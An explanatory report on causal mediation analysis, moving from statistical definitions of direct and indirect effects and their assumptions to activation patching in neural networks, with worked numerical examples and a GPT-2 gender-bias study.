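# Causal mediation analysis for attributing a model's numerical output to its internal activations

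## What does it mean to trace a predicted number to an activation?

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on the risk of stroke comes from its effect on blood pressure. Researchers have since applied the method to neural networks, where the cause is the input, the outcome is the output, and the mediators are activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. When the output is itself a number (a house price, a demand forecast, the answer to a sum), the analysis scores each activation by roughly how far the output moves when that one activation takes a different value. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) regard the whole study of language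 models' inner workings as a search for such mediators.

### From an input to a number

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple arithmetic stages called layers. The input, such as a description of a house, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An *activation* is a number, or a vector (an ordered list) of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations vary with the input. A neuron is a unit that computes one such number, and a layer usually contains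 many neurons.

Much of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models and many forecasting models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be fragments of words or stretches of a time series, and keeps a vector for each. This vector is the *residual stream*, a running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers take their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions. If *h* is the stream before the layer, then

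*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), and *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

Attn is the summed output of several attention heads. A head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens, uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each token separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as most accounts do for simplicity. At any depth, the stream equals the original input vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. These additions are not independent, since a head in layer 10 computes its output from a stream that already includes the output of layer 3.

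A *component* is whatever part of the network a researcher chooses to study, such as a neuron, an attention head, or the output of a whole layer. The choice matters because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, treating the entire network as a single mediator would trivially explain everything.

A network that predicts a number usually computes it from its final vector with a linear layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes this layer as *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the final vector, *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The layer multiplies each entry of *h* by its weight, adds the products, and then adds *b*. With *h* = (4, 1, 3), *w* = (10, 5, −2) and *b* = 1, the output is 40 + 5 − 6 + 1 = 40. The models that Nadaf studied do the same arithmetic with 4,096 entries in *h*.

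### Which number?

A final layer of this kind is called a *regression head*. By far the most common version returns a single point, according to Song and Bahri's *Decoding-based Regression* (2025). Other heads return a distribution. A Gaussian head gives a mean and a variance. A histogram head gives a probability for each of many bins, and is more robust and performs better in many applications, according to *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025). A forecasting model returns a number for every future time step, sometimes with a distribution around each. A reward model scores how good a piece of text is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model.

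A language model can also write a number as text, in which case no single output equals, say, 1.23. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the number appears as a string of tokens, "1", then a point, then "2", then "3". The usual training objective does not account for how close a predicted number is to the target. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) gives the example of a target of 1.0, where squared error is much smaller for a prediction of 0.9 than for 0.1, but the standard language-modelling loss treats the two as different tokens. To get a number from the model, one can parse the text, average the candidate numbers weighted by their probabilities, or attach a regression head to the model's internal vectors.

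The analysis needs a single number from the model's output, called the *readout*. A component's contribution is a difference between two values of the output, and ranking components requires these differences to be on the same scale. For a reward model or a single-point regression head, the readout is more or less given. For a model that outputs a histogram, the analyst has to choose how to summarize it. Song and Bahri note that the mean is the best summary under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the mode if only exact hits count. They also warn that when a model writes numbers as tokens, a tiny probability of a huge value can shift the mean substantially.

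For a 24-hour forecast, the readout might be the total, the peak, or the value at six in the evening. An activation that raises the morning values and lowers the evening values by the same amount has no effect on the total but a large effect on the difference between morning and evening. The choice of readout matters more with written numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes experiments on addition and subtraction in which the readout is the probability of particular variants of the written result. If an intervention makes a model write 200 instead of 199, every digit changes but the value changes by only one. Whether that counts as a large effect depends on the readout, not the network. Mueller and colleagues allow any scalar as the readout, including the value of another internal variable. The scores also depend on whether the readout is expressed in raw units, as a logarithm, or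 as a fraction of some gap.

An analyst whose model forecasts an absurd peak in demand for Tuesday would want these scores to find which part of the computation produced it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the difficulty of debugging opaque models as one reason for looking inside them. Nadaf stresses that a language model trained against a reward model with the wrong preferences inherits them, often in amplified form, so an auditor might want to find where in a reward model length is driving the score instead of quality. Other people want to understand how models calculate. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) recounts earlier work in which researchers switched off a sparse set of neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers, and saw a language model's arithmetic collapse while many of its other abilities stayed comparatively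 intact.

### Information, correlation and causal contribution

An activation can be related to a model's output in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can contain information about the output, so that seeing only the activation would help someone predict the output. It can vary with the output across inputs. Finally, changing the activation can change the output.

Consider a toy network that predicts the price of a house, in thousands of euros, from its floor area in square metres and its age in years. It has three neurons:

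- A = area
- B = 3 × area − 2 × age
- C = 1, whatever the house

The final layer computes price = 0 × A + 1 × B + 40 × C. For a ten-year-old house of 100 square metres, A is 100, B is 280 and the price is 320. For a house of the same age but 150 square metres, A is 150, B is 430 and the price is 470.

Neuron A contains information about the price, since the floor area can be calculated exactly from it. Across the houses of an ordinary town, it also rises and falls with the price. But overwriting A with any value leaves the price unchanged, because the final layer gives it a weight of zero and nothing else uses it. Neuron C never varies, so it carries no information about any house and correlates with nothing, yet setting it to zero lowers every price by 40.

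An activation can also contain information about the target without being correlated with it. In one test problem from *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the target is the square of the sum of 50 random features, each centred on zero. An activation equal to that sum would determine the target completely, but its correlation with the target would be zero, because large negative sums give the same squares as large positive ones.

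The standard tool for testing what information an activation contains is a *probe*, a small model (often a linear one) trained to predict some quantity from the activation. In a deterministic network, the input fixes every activation, so the information a probe finds was already in the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore says the interesting issue is how the network organises and uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) criticises early work for largely assuming that a model uses what a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

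*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this can happen, using a small network similar in structure to neuron A. The network adds three integers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three activations equal *i* + *j*, *k* and *i* + *j* + *k*, and their output weights are 0, 0 and 1, so only the third affects the output. A researcher using probes would find *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly encoded in the first two, and might wrongly conclude that the network first adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k*.

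The problem also seems to arise in real networks, which aren't built with convenient zeros. TabPFN is a network that takes a table of labelled examples together with a new row and predicts the missing value in one forward pass. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when the target is *a* · *b* + *c*, a probe can recover the intermediate product *a* · *b* from the middle layers, and treats this as strong evidence that the network works through the formula in order. The probe result shows that the product is present in the middle layers, but not that later layers use it. The study leaves that question to future interventions.

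Gupta and colleagues did intervene on a later version of TabPFN with the same formula, but they removed whole attention heads rather than intervening on the product itself. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention on few places to the same degree, yet removing one moved the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations while removing the other did almost nothing. The larger effect is modest, but about five times that of either other head at any layer.

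*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine forecasting models on artificial series with known properties, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. Probes read these properties from the models' internal vectors very well, scoring above 0.95 in 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, where a score of 1 matches an estimator given the law behind the series. But when the researchers changed a property in the input, the model's forecast moved, in the median case, only 0.46 times as far in the right direction as the forecast of a similarly informed reference. Three models' forecasts moved the wrong way when the trend slope changed.

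Unlike neuron A, these internal vectors could affect the output. Yang and colleagues could produce the correct change in the forecast by editing them directly, but changing the input mostly moved the vectors in some other direction. So an activation can hold the information and be able to change the output, yet these two facts may have little to do with each other. The researchers also caution that a successful edit does not establish that the model naturally uses the direction they edited.

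### Interventions and comparisons

Setting a variable differs from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a standard example, the barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one. An *intervention*, such as moving the needle, sets a variable to a value, cuts it off from its usual causes, and leaves everything else to follow. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(*X* = *x*). Philosophers call such a change surgical, meaning that it can affect the outcome only through *X*.

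It is easy to intervene on an activation in a network. A program stops the forward pass at a chosen component, overwrites the activation, and runs the remaining layers. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the fundamental problem of causal inference as the impossibility of observing the same unit both with and without a treatment. For example, a child who has spent fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent it on the old one, so researchers rely on averages over many children. A deterministic network, however, can run twice on the same input, once with the original activation and once with the altered one, and the difference between the outputs is the effect for that input.

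Holland writes that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause," so to state the effect of a treatment, one has to name the alternative. The same is true of an activation in a network. For the larger house, neuron B had the value 430 and the predicted price was 470. B contributed 150 compared with the house of 100 square metres, 30 compared with a house of the same age and 140 square metres, where B is 400, and 430 compared with zero. Neuron C contributes 40 compared with zero and nothing compared with any other house. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, so the question "why did the model predict 470?" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

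For this reason, most analyses compare a pair of inputs. The *clean input* is the one whose output the researcher wants to explain, and the *contrast input* (many papers say "corrupted") is the one it is compared with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists these two inputs, an internal site and a scalar metric as the ingredients of an experiment, and advises that the inputs should differ in a controlled way. In the toy network, for example, if the contrast is a 40-year-old house of 100 square metres, B is 220, the price is 260, and B accounts for a difference of 210. Of this, 150 comes from area and 60 from age, but the score for B does not separate them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating pairs of series with the same random noise and a single property changed. Reward models come with ready-made pairs, the preferred and the rejected answer, which Nadaf counts as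 an advantage. But these pairs are not well controlled, because two answers to the same prompt can easily differ in length, tone and correctness at once.

The effect of changing an activation can also depend on the rest of the network. It doesn't in the toy example, because the final layer only adds. But suppose the price were floor area times a rate for the district. Going from 100 to 150 square metres would add 150 where the rate is 3 and 300 where it is 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states more generally that in nonlinear systems, a causal effect holds only relative to the values of the other causes. When the two houses differ in district as well as size, the researcher must therefore decide which district's rate to use when changing the activation for size.

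## How does statistics split an effect into direct and indirect parts?

A drug may prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure, but the benefit of a given drop in pressure can depend on whether the patient is taking the drug. For decades, the usual method in the social sciences assumed no such dependence.

### Multiplying two coefficients

The method owes its popularity to a 1986 article by the social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) set it out in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* as a pair of linear regressions. With *A* for the treatment, *M* for the mediator and *Y* for the outcome, and leaving out background variables such as age,

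*M* = *c*₁ + *αA* + error, and *Y* = *c*₂ + *τA* + *βM* + error.

Here *α* is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and *β* is the effect of the mediator on the outcome when the treatment stays the same. The indirect effect is the product *αβ*, and the direct effect is *τ*. Regressing *Y* on *A* alone gives the total effect, which equals *αβ* + *τ*, so subtracting *τ* from the total effect also gives the indirect effect.

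The running example is JOBS II, a randomised trial that offered some unemployed workers a job-search workshop and others a booklet of tips. The hypothesis was that the workshop would relieve depression by making people more confident about finding work. On scales from one to five, the workshop raised confidence by 0.100. The indirect effect on depression was −0.016, which implies that each extra point of confidence lowered depression by about 0.16. The direct effect was twice as large, at −0.032, but its confidence interval ran from −0.107 to 0.046.

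The product gives the indirect effect because *β* is the same with and without the treatment. If confidence instead helps more, or less, after a workshop, the outcome equation needs another term, *κAM*, and the indirect effect is *αβ* for people without the treatment but *α*(*β* + *κ*) for people with it. For JOBS II, the two estimates were −0.021 and −0.014, with little evidence of a real difference. The product also does not carry over simply to nonlinear models, such as a logistic regression for whether a worker has found a job. Imai, Keele and Tingley make the more basic objection that the regression approach offers no general definition of an indirect effect, only a coefficient in a particular model.

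### Combining two treatments

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) define these effects without depending on a regression. Both use potential outcomes, the outcomes that the same person would have under different treatments. *M*(*a*) is the value that the mediator takes under treatment *a*, and *Y*(*a*, *m*) is the outcome under treatment *a* when someone sets the mediator to *m*. Substituting *M*(*a*′) for *m* gives *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)), the outcome under treatment *a* with the mediator at the value it would have had under a reference treatment *a*′. For a neural network, *a* would be the clean input and *a*′ the contrast input.

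Take a system in which an input *x* goes from 0 to 1, and

*M* = 2*x*, *Y* = 3*M* + 4*x* + *xM*.

The mediator goes from 0 to 2. Pairing each value of *x* with each value of *M* gives four outcomes:

- *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 0, when nothing moves
- *Y*(1, *M*(0)) = 4, when only *x* moves
- *Y*(0, *M*(1)) = 6, when only the mediator moves
- *Y*(1, *M*(1)) = 6 + 4 + 2 = 12, when both move

Every effect in the table is a difference between two of these outcomes, except the interaction term, which uses all four. In a population, each effect is an average over people.

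| Effect | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)) | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| Pure direct effect | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Total direct effect | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Pure indirect effect | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Total indirect effect | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
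| Interaction term | total indirect − pure indirect | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The term *xM* stays at zero unless both *x* and *M* change, so neither pure effect includes it. The pure effects add up to 10, and the interaction term adds the remaining 2. An analyst who wants only two parts must add the interaction to one of them, and nothing in the equations favours either choice. Adding it to the indirect part gives a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 8, so the mediator accounts for two thirds of the total. Adding it to the direct part makes both effects 6, so the mediator accounts for half.

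Without the *xM* term, the last outcome is 10 instead of 12. Both direct effects are then 4, and both indirect effects are 6, which equals the product of coefficients, 2 × 3. With the term, the two versions of each effect differ, and the gap grows with the size of the change in *x*. If *x* goes from 0 to 2, the pure direct effect doubles to 8 and the pure indirect effect doubles to 12, but the interaction term quadruples from 2 to 8 because it is the product of the changes in *x* and *M*.

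In the earlier example, a house's price equals its floor area times its district's rate. The extra floor area adds 150 to the price at the old district's rate, which is the pure indirect effect through floor area, and 300 at the new district's rate, which is the total indirect effect.

The *controlled direct effect*, *Y*(*a*, *m*) − *Y*(*a*′, *m*), is the effect when the mediator is held at one chosen value *m* for everyone. In the example it is 4 + *m*, so holding *M* at 10 gives 14. Pearl points out that there is no corresponding controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can't switch off the direct path.

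Pearl justifies the more complicated definitions with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if chemists removed the side effect. The controlled direct effect doesn't measure this, because it assumes every patient takes the same dose of aspirin, and people take aspirin for other headaches too. The pure direct effect does measure it, because it assumes each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

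A treatment's entire effect can come from its interaction with the mediator. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin, the mediator, only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. This patient does not recover on the drug without aspirin, so the pure direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the pure indirect effect is also zero.

The names vary between authors. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect, with the treatment held at its reference value. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses the same phrase for the total indirect effect, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which follows his usage. In the worked example, the natural indirect effect is therefore 6 for Pearl and 8 for VanderWeele. The rest of this report uses the unambiguous names "pure" and "total", even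 where a source uses other names.

### Estimating the effects from data

The worked example comes with its equations, but in studies of people, researchers observe only *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) for those who had the treatment and *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)) for those who did not, never the mixed outcomes. A randomised trial is enough to estimate the average total effect. But Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment does not by itself separate the direct effect from the indirect one, even in a crossover trial, where each person gets both treatments in turn. They also showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give biased results.

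To estimate a mixed outcome, analysts combine information from the two groups:

E[*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))] = Σₘ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *M* = *m*] × P(*M* = *m* | *A* = *a*′).

E means an average and P means a probability. Suppose 60% of people who attend a workshop end up confident, compared with 40% of those who don't attend. Among attenders, the confident average 10 on a wellbeing scale and the rest average 5. The formula weights the attenders' averages by the non-attenders' percentages, giving 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. This estimates what the attenders' average wellbeing would be if the workshop had not changed their confidence. Their actual average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the total indirect effect through confidence is 8 − 7 = 1.

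This calculation needs several assumptions. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), a review of published studies, lists four:

- no unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the outcome
- no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome
- no unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the mediator
- no variable that the treatment affects goes on to affect both the mediator and the outcome

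Both groups must also contain people at every relevant value of the mediator. The worked example does not meet this condition, because *M* is always 2*x*. The data would never include *x* = 1 with *M* = 0, so an analyst could not distinguish the true equation from *Y* = 6*M*, under which the whole effect would be indirect.

Randomising the treatment prevents confounding of the treatment's own effects, but the mediator and the outcome can still have common causes. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students each watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version made students care more about order and tolerate the Klan less, and the hypothesis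 was that the first change caused the second. But the experimenters could not randomise students' attitudes to order, and conservative students may care more about order and also, in some cases, be more sympathetic to groups like the Klan.

Variables that the treatment affects are harder to handle. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (2026) gives an example from cardiac arrest, with bystander CPR as the treatment and the return of circulation before hospital as the mediator. A patient's initial heart rhythm is an obvious variable to adjust for, but it is first recorded after compressions have begun and may already reflect them. Measuring such a variable doesn't solve the problem. Estimating the mixed outcome requires the patient's rhythm with CPR to predict how they fare and their rhythm without CPR to predict whether circulation returns, but each patient's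 rhythm can be observed only with CPR or only without it. The researchers therefore report the rhythm-adjusted estimates only as a conservative lower bound.

Imai, Keele and Tingley combine the requirements into one assumption, *sequential ignorability*. Among people with the same background variables *X*, it requires that

{*Y*(*a*′, *m*), *M*(*a*)} ⊥ *A*, and *Y*(*a*′, *m*) ⊥ *M*(*a*) given *A* = *a*,

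for every combination of *a* and *a*′, including those where the two are equal. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In words, the treatment is as good as random among people with the same background, and the mediator is as good as random among people with the same background and the same treatment. A randomised trial guarantees the part about the treatment. The part about the mediator is a strong assumption, and the observed data cannot test it directly.

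Analysts can't test sequential ignorability, so they ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. An omitted variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome makes the errors in the two regressions correlated. This correlation, *ρ*, is zero under sequential ignorability. The analyst recalculates the indirect effect for other values of *ρ* and finds the value at which the effect disappears. In JOBS II, the total indirect effect disappears at *ρ* = −0.165 and the pure one at −0.245, and their confidence intervals include zero once *ρ* reaches −0.06 and −0.09, respectively. In the newscast experiment, *ρ* had to reach 0.48 for the effect to disappear. A fairly weak omitted variable could therefore explain the JOBS II result. There is no absolute threshold for a safe value of *ρ*, so these values are most useful for comparing studies.

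### An assumption about two worlds

One easily overlooked condition of sequential ignorability is that, when *a* and *a*′ differ, a person's outcome under one treatment must be unrelated to their mediator value under the other. Statisticians call this *cross-world independence* because no person is ever in both situations.

In the workshop example, the calculation goes wrong if the 40% who would be confident without the workshop also benefit most from combining confidence with attendance. Suppose they would average 12 as confident attenders, compared with 10 for confident attenders in general. The correct mixed outcome is then 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 instead of 7, and the total indirect effect is 0.2 instead of 1. Even an experimenter who could randomise both attendance and confidence would not detect the error, because confident and unconfident attenders would still average 10 and 5.

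Cross-world independence is different from the fourth assumption in the list, as Andrews and Didelez (2020) show in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. Researchers often equate the two, including in the 2021 review and the CPR study. Andrews and Didelez use the example of knee-replacement surgery, which might improve quality of life by letting people walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages the natural knee joint and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, the gene slows walking. With surgery, it no longer affects walking, because the joint is artificial, but it lowers quality of life through scarring. The gene doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either situation, but it biases the formula because it connects a person's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with it.

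Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this example, with effect sizes they considered plausible. For a continuous measure of quality of life, the error in the direct and indirect effects reached about three standard deviations of the unexplained variation. For a yes-or-no measure, the error never exceeded about 0.04, but that can be a large share of a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the data in that case were compatible with any direct effect from −0.424 to 0.566.

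Without further assumptions, an experiment on people can give only such bounds. Andrews and Didelez argue that cross-world independence can't be tested, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes two trials that come close. One randomises treatment and mediator together, which reveals *Y*(*a*, *m*), and the other randomises treatment alone, which reveals the distribution of *M*(*a*′). An analyst needs cross-world independence to combine the results. To check it, researchers would have to observe a person under one treatment, restore everything to its original state, and observe the same person under the other. This is rarely possible with people, but a researcher can do it with a network by running it again.

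Critics conclude that effects of this kind are not scientific quantities. Robins and Richardson (2010) illustrate the objection in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* with a case in which an analyst's estimate of the pure direct effect is wrong, even though every prediction she could check by intervening on the treatment, mediator or outcome is right. But they do not think this settles the matter, because many experiments that are possible in principle are infeasible or unethical, and the ones researchers do run rest on untestable assumptions of their own, such as that the intervention changed nothing else.

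Robins and Richardson also suggest giving the pure direct effect an experimental meaning by imagining the treatment split into parts. If one component of a vaccine acted only through the mediator and another only through other pathways, a trial could give people one without the other. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, find this more credible for vaccines, whose ingredients actually differ, than for many other treatments.

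Nabi and Benkeser propose looking for a baseline variable that determines what the mediator would have been without treatment. Suppose a town chlorinates its water, and the mediator is contamination at the household tap. If, without chlorination, taps would be contaminated exactly where there is a source upstream, then an analyst who knows whether there is a source also knows *M*(0) and can work within a single world. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such variables exist in most settings.

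Researchers do not need to assume cross-world independence if the treatment and the mediator do not interact in any individual. But the pure and total effects are then equal, even though their definitions allow them to differ.

### Changing the question

Another response is to stop asking for each person's own mediator value. An *interventional effect* replaces *M*(*a*′) with *M*\*(*a*′), a random draw from the values the mediator takes under *a*′ among people with the same background variables. The interventional indirect effect is then

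E[*Y*(*a*′, *M*\*(*a*))] − E[*Y*(*a*′, *M*\*(*a*′))].

The interventional decomposition needs no cross-world assumption, because each term describes something an experimenter could in principle do to a group of people. In *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) developed a version of it for several mediators at once, partly because the usual assumptions fail when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

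*Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how much diabetes in pregnancy would fall if women who had difficult childhoods had the same distribution of body mass index as women who did not. The answer could be useful to a health service, but it describes the effect of shifting a distribution, which doesn't necessarily explain how childhood adversity causes diabetes. Nabi and Benkeser add that the imagined policy is often odd, since doctors rarely assign anything by random draw. The direct and indirect parts also may not add up to the total effect, particularly when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

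According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), an analyst who drops the assumption of cross-world independence can keep the same formulas by modifying the definitions. In the workshop example, the formula for the mixed outcome gives 7, which is exactly the average if attenders are given confidence at random, at the non-attenders' rate of 40%. It is wrong by 0.8 only as an estimate of the average when each attender keeps the confidence they would have had without the workshop. In the system where *M* = 2*x*, the two definitions agree because *M*(0) is always 0, so a random draw from it is also 0.

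## How is an indirect effect measured inside a neural network?

Measuring the outcome *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) in a neural network takes one extra forward pass. A program runs the network on the clean input *a* and overwrites a single activation with the value it took on the contrast input *a*′. No clinical trial can measure the corresponding outcome for a patient, which is how they would fare on a drug while keeping the blood pressure they would have had without it.

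### Activation patching

Researchers usually call this *activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" among its other names. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input, and store its activations and the readout *Y*(*a*).
2. Run it on the contrast input, and store the activations and *Y*(*a*′).
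3. Run it again on one of the two inputs. At the chosen component, overwrite the activation with the stored value from the other input, then let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new readout with the unpatched readout for the same input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

Patching a component affects only the activations downstream of it. If a head in layer 3 feeds a head in layer 10, patching the first also changes the output of the second, and the first head's score includes the effect of that change on the model's output.

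Step 3 allows two versions. *Denoising* reruns the contrast input with the component's clean value, and the change is

*Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)),

which is the pure indirect effect. *Noising* reruns the clean input with the component's contrast value, and the readout falls by

*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)),

which is the total indirect effect. Both expressions match the statistical definitions term by term, because an unpatched run on *a* is just a run in which the component has the value *M*(*a*). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the correspondence for attention heads and MLPs in a transformer, and report that noising is currently the default. The direct effects need no further runs. The noised readout minus *Y*(*a*′), for example, is the pure direct effect.

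Swapping the labels "clean" and "contrast" turns the pure effect into the total effect with its sign reversed. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the readout when the component has its natural value minus the readout when it has some other value. This formula covers both noising and denoising, so a published "indirect effect" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which input the researchers reran.

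For one pair of inputs, the first two steps take two forward passes, and scoring each component takes one more per direction. Scoring *N* components therefore takes *N* + 2 passes for noising or denoising alone and 2*N* + 2 for both. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads, so scoring them all in both directions takes 290 passes. Doing so for the 1,000 pairs of prompts that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used in one experiment takes 290,000. Scoring neurons takes far more passes because there are many more of them than heads, and the number grows further if a researcher wants a separate score at each token. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, before moving to smaller ones. Other researchers estimate the scores from gradients instead.

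### A network with two activations

Suppose a network has two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input, and the output is

*y* = 10(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − 10 ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1),

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Scoring *h*₁ takes four runs:

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 1 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
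| Contrast input | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Clean input, *h*₁ from contrast (noising) | 0 | 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Contrast input, *h*₁ from clean (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The total effect is 10. Noising *h*₁ changes nothing, so its total indirect effect is 0. Denoising *h*₁ restores all 10, so its pure indirect effect is 10. The same holds for *h*₂. Both measurements are correct, but an analyst who only noised would conclude that neither activation matters, and one who only denoised would credit each with the entire effect.

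Either activation is enough to produce an output of 10, as in a logical OR. If the output were *y* = 10 ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) instead, the network would need both, as in a logical AND. The clean output would still be 10 and the contrast output 0, but noising *h*₁ would reduce the output from 10 to 0, and denoising it would leave the output at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that noising reveals both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR, while denoising does the reverse. They describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the output, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

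A software default can therefore determine what a researcher finds. *reward-lens*, Nadaf's library for reward models, noises by default. It copies activations from the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one, then divides the change by the original gap in score, so 1 means the patch has eliminated the preference. Two redundant activations like *h*₁ and *h*₂ would both score 0.

Denoising also tends to pick out components late in a chain. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". With random words as the contrast, noising picks out the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything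 upstream. Restoring the head alone doesn't help because the other word is still wrong.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Researchers had already forced individual neurons on or off, for example in image generators. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to language models to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

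To score a neuron, they ran the original prompt with that neuron set to the value it had on the edited prompt. The edited prompt therefore serves as the clean input, and their "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect. They patched neurons at the position of the profession word, using 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, for a total of 2,873 prompts.

They tested attention heads with longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The readout compared the continuations "was screaming", which would make "she" the farmer, and "was caring", which would make her the nurse. The edit changed "she" to "he". The mediators were the heads' attention weights rather than the heads' outputs. These weights determine how much each head takes from each earlier word.

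In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. A greedy search chose these heads by adding, at each step, the one that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of neurons had as much effect as patching every neuron, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer. These small groups could match the full sets partly because many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, offsetting those that increased it.

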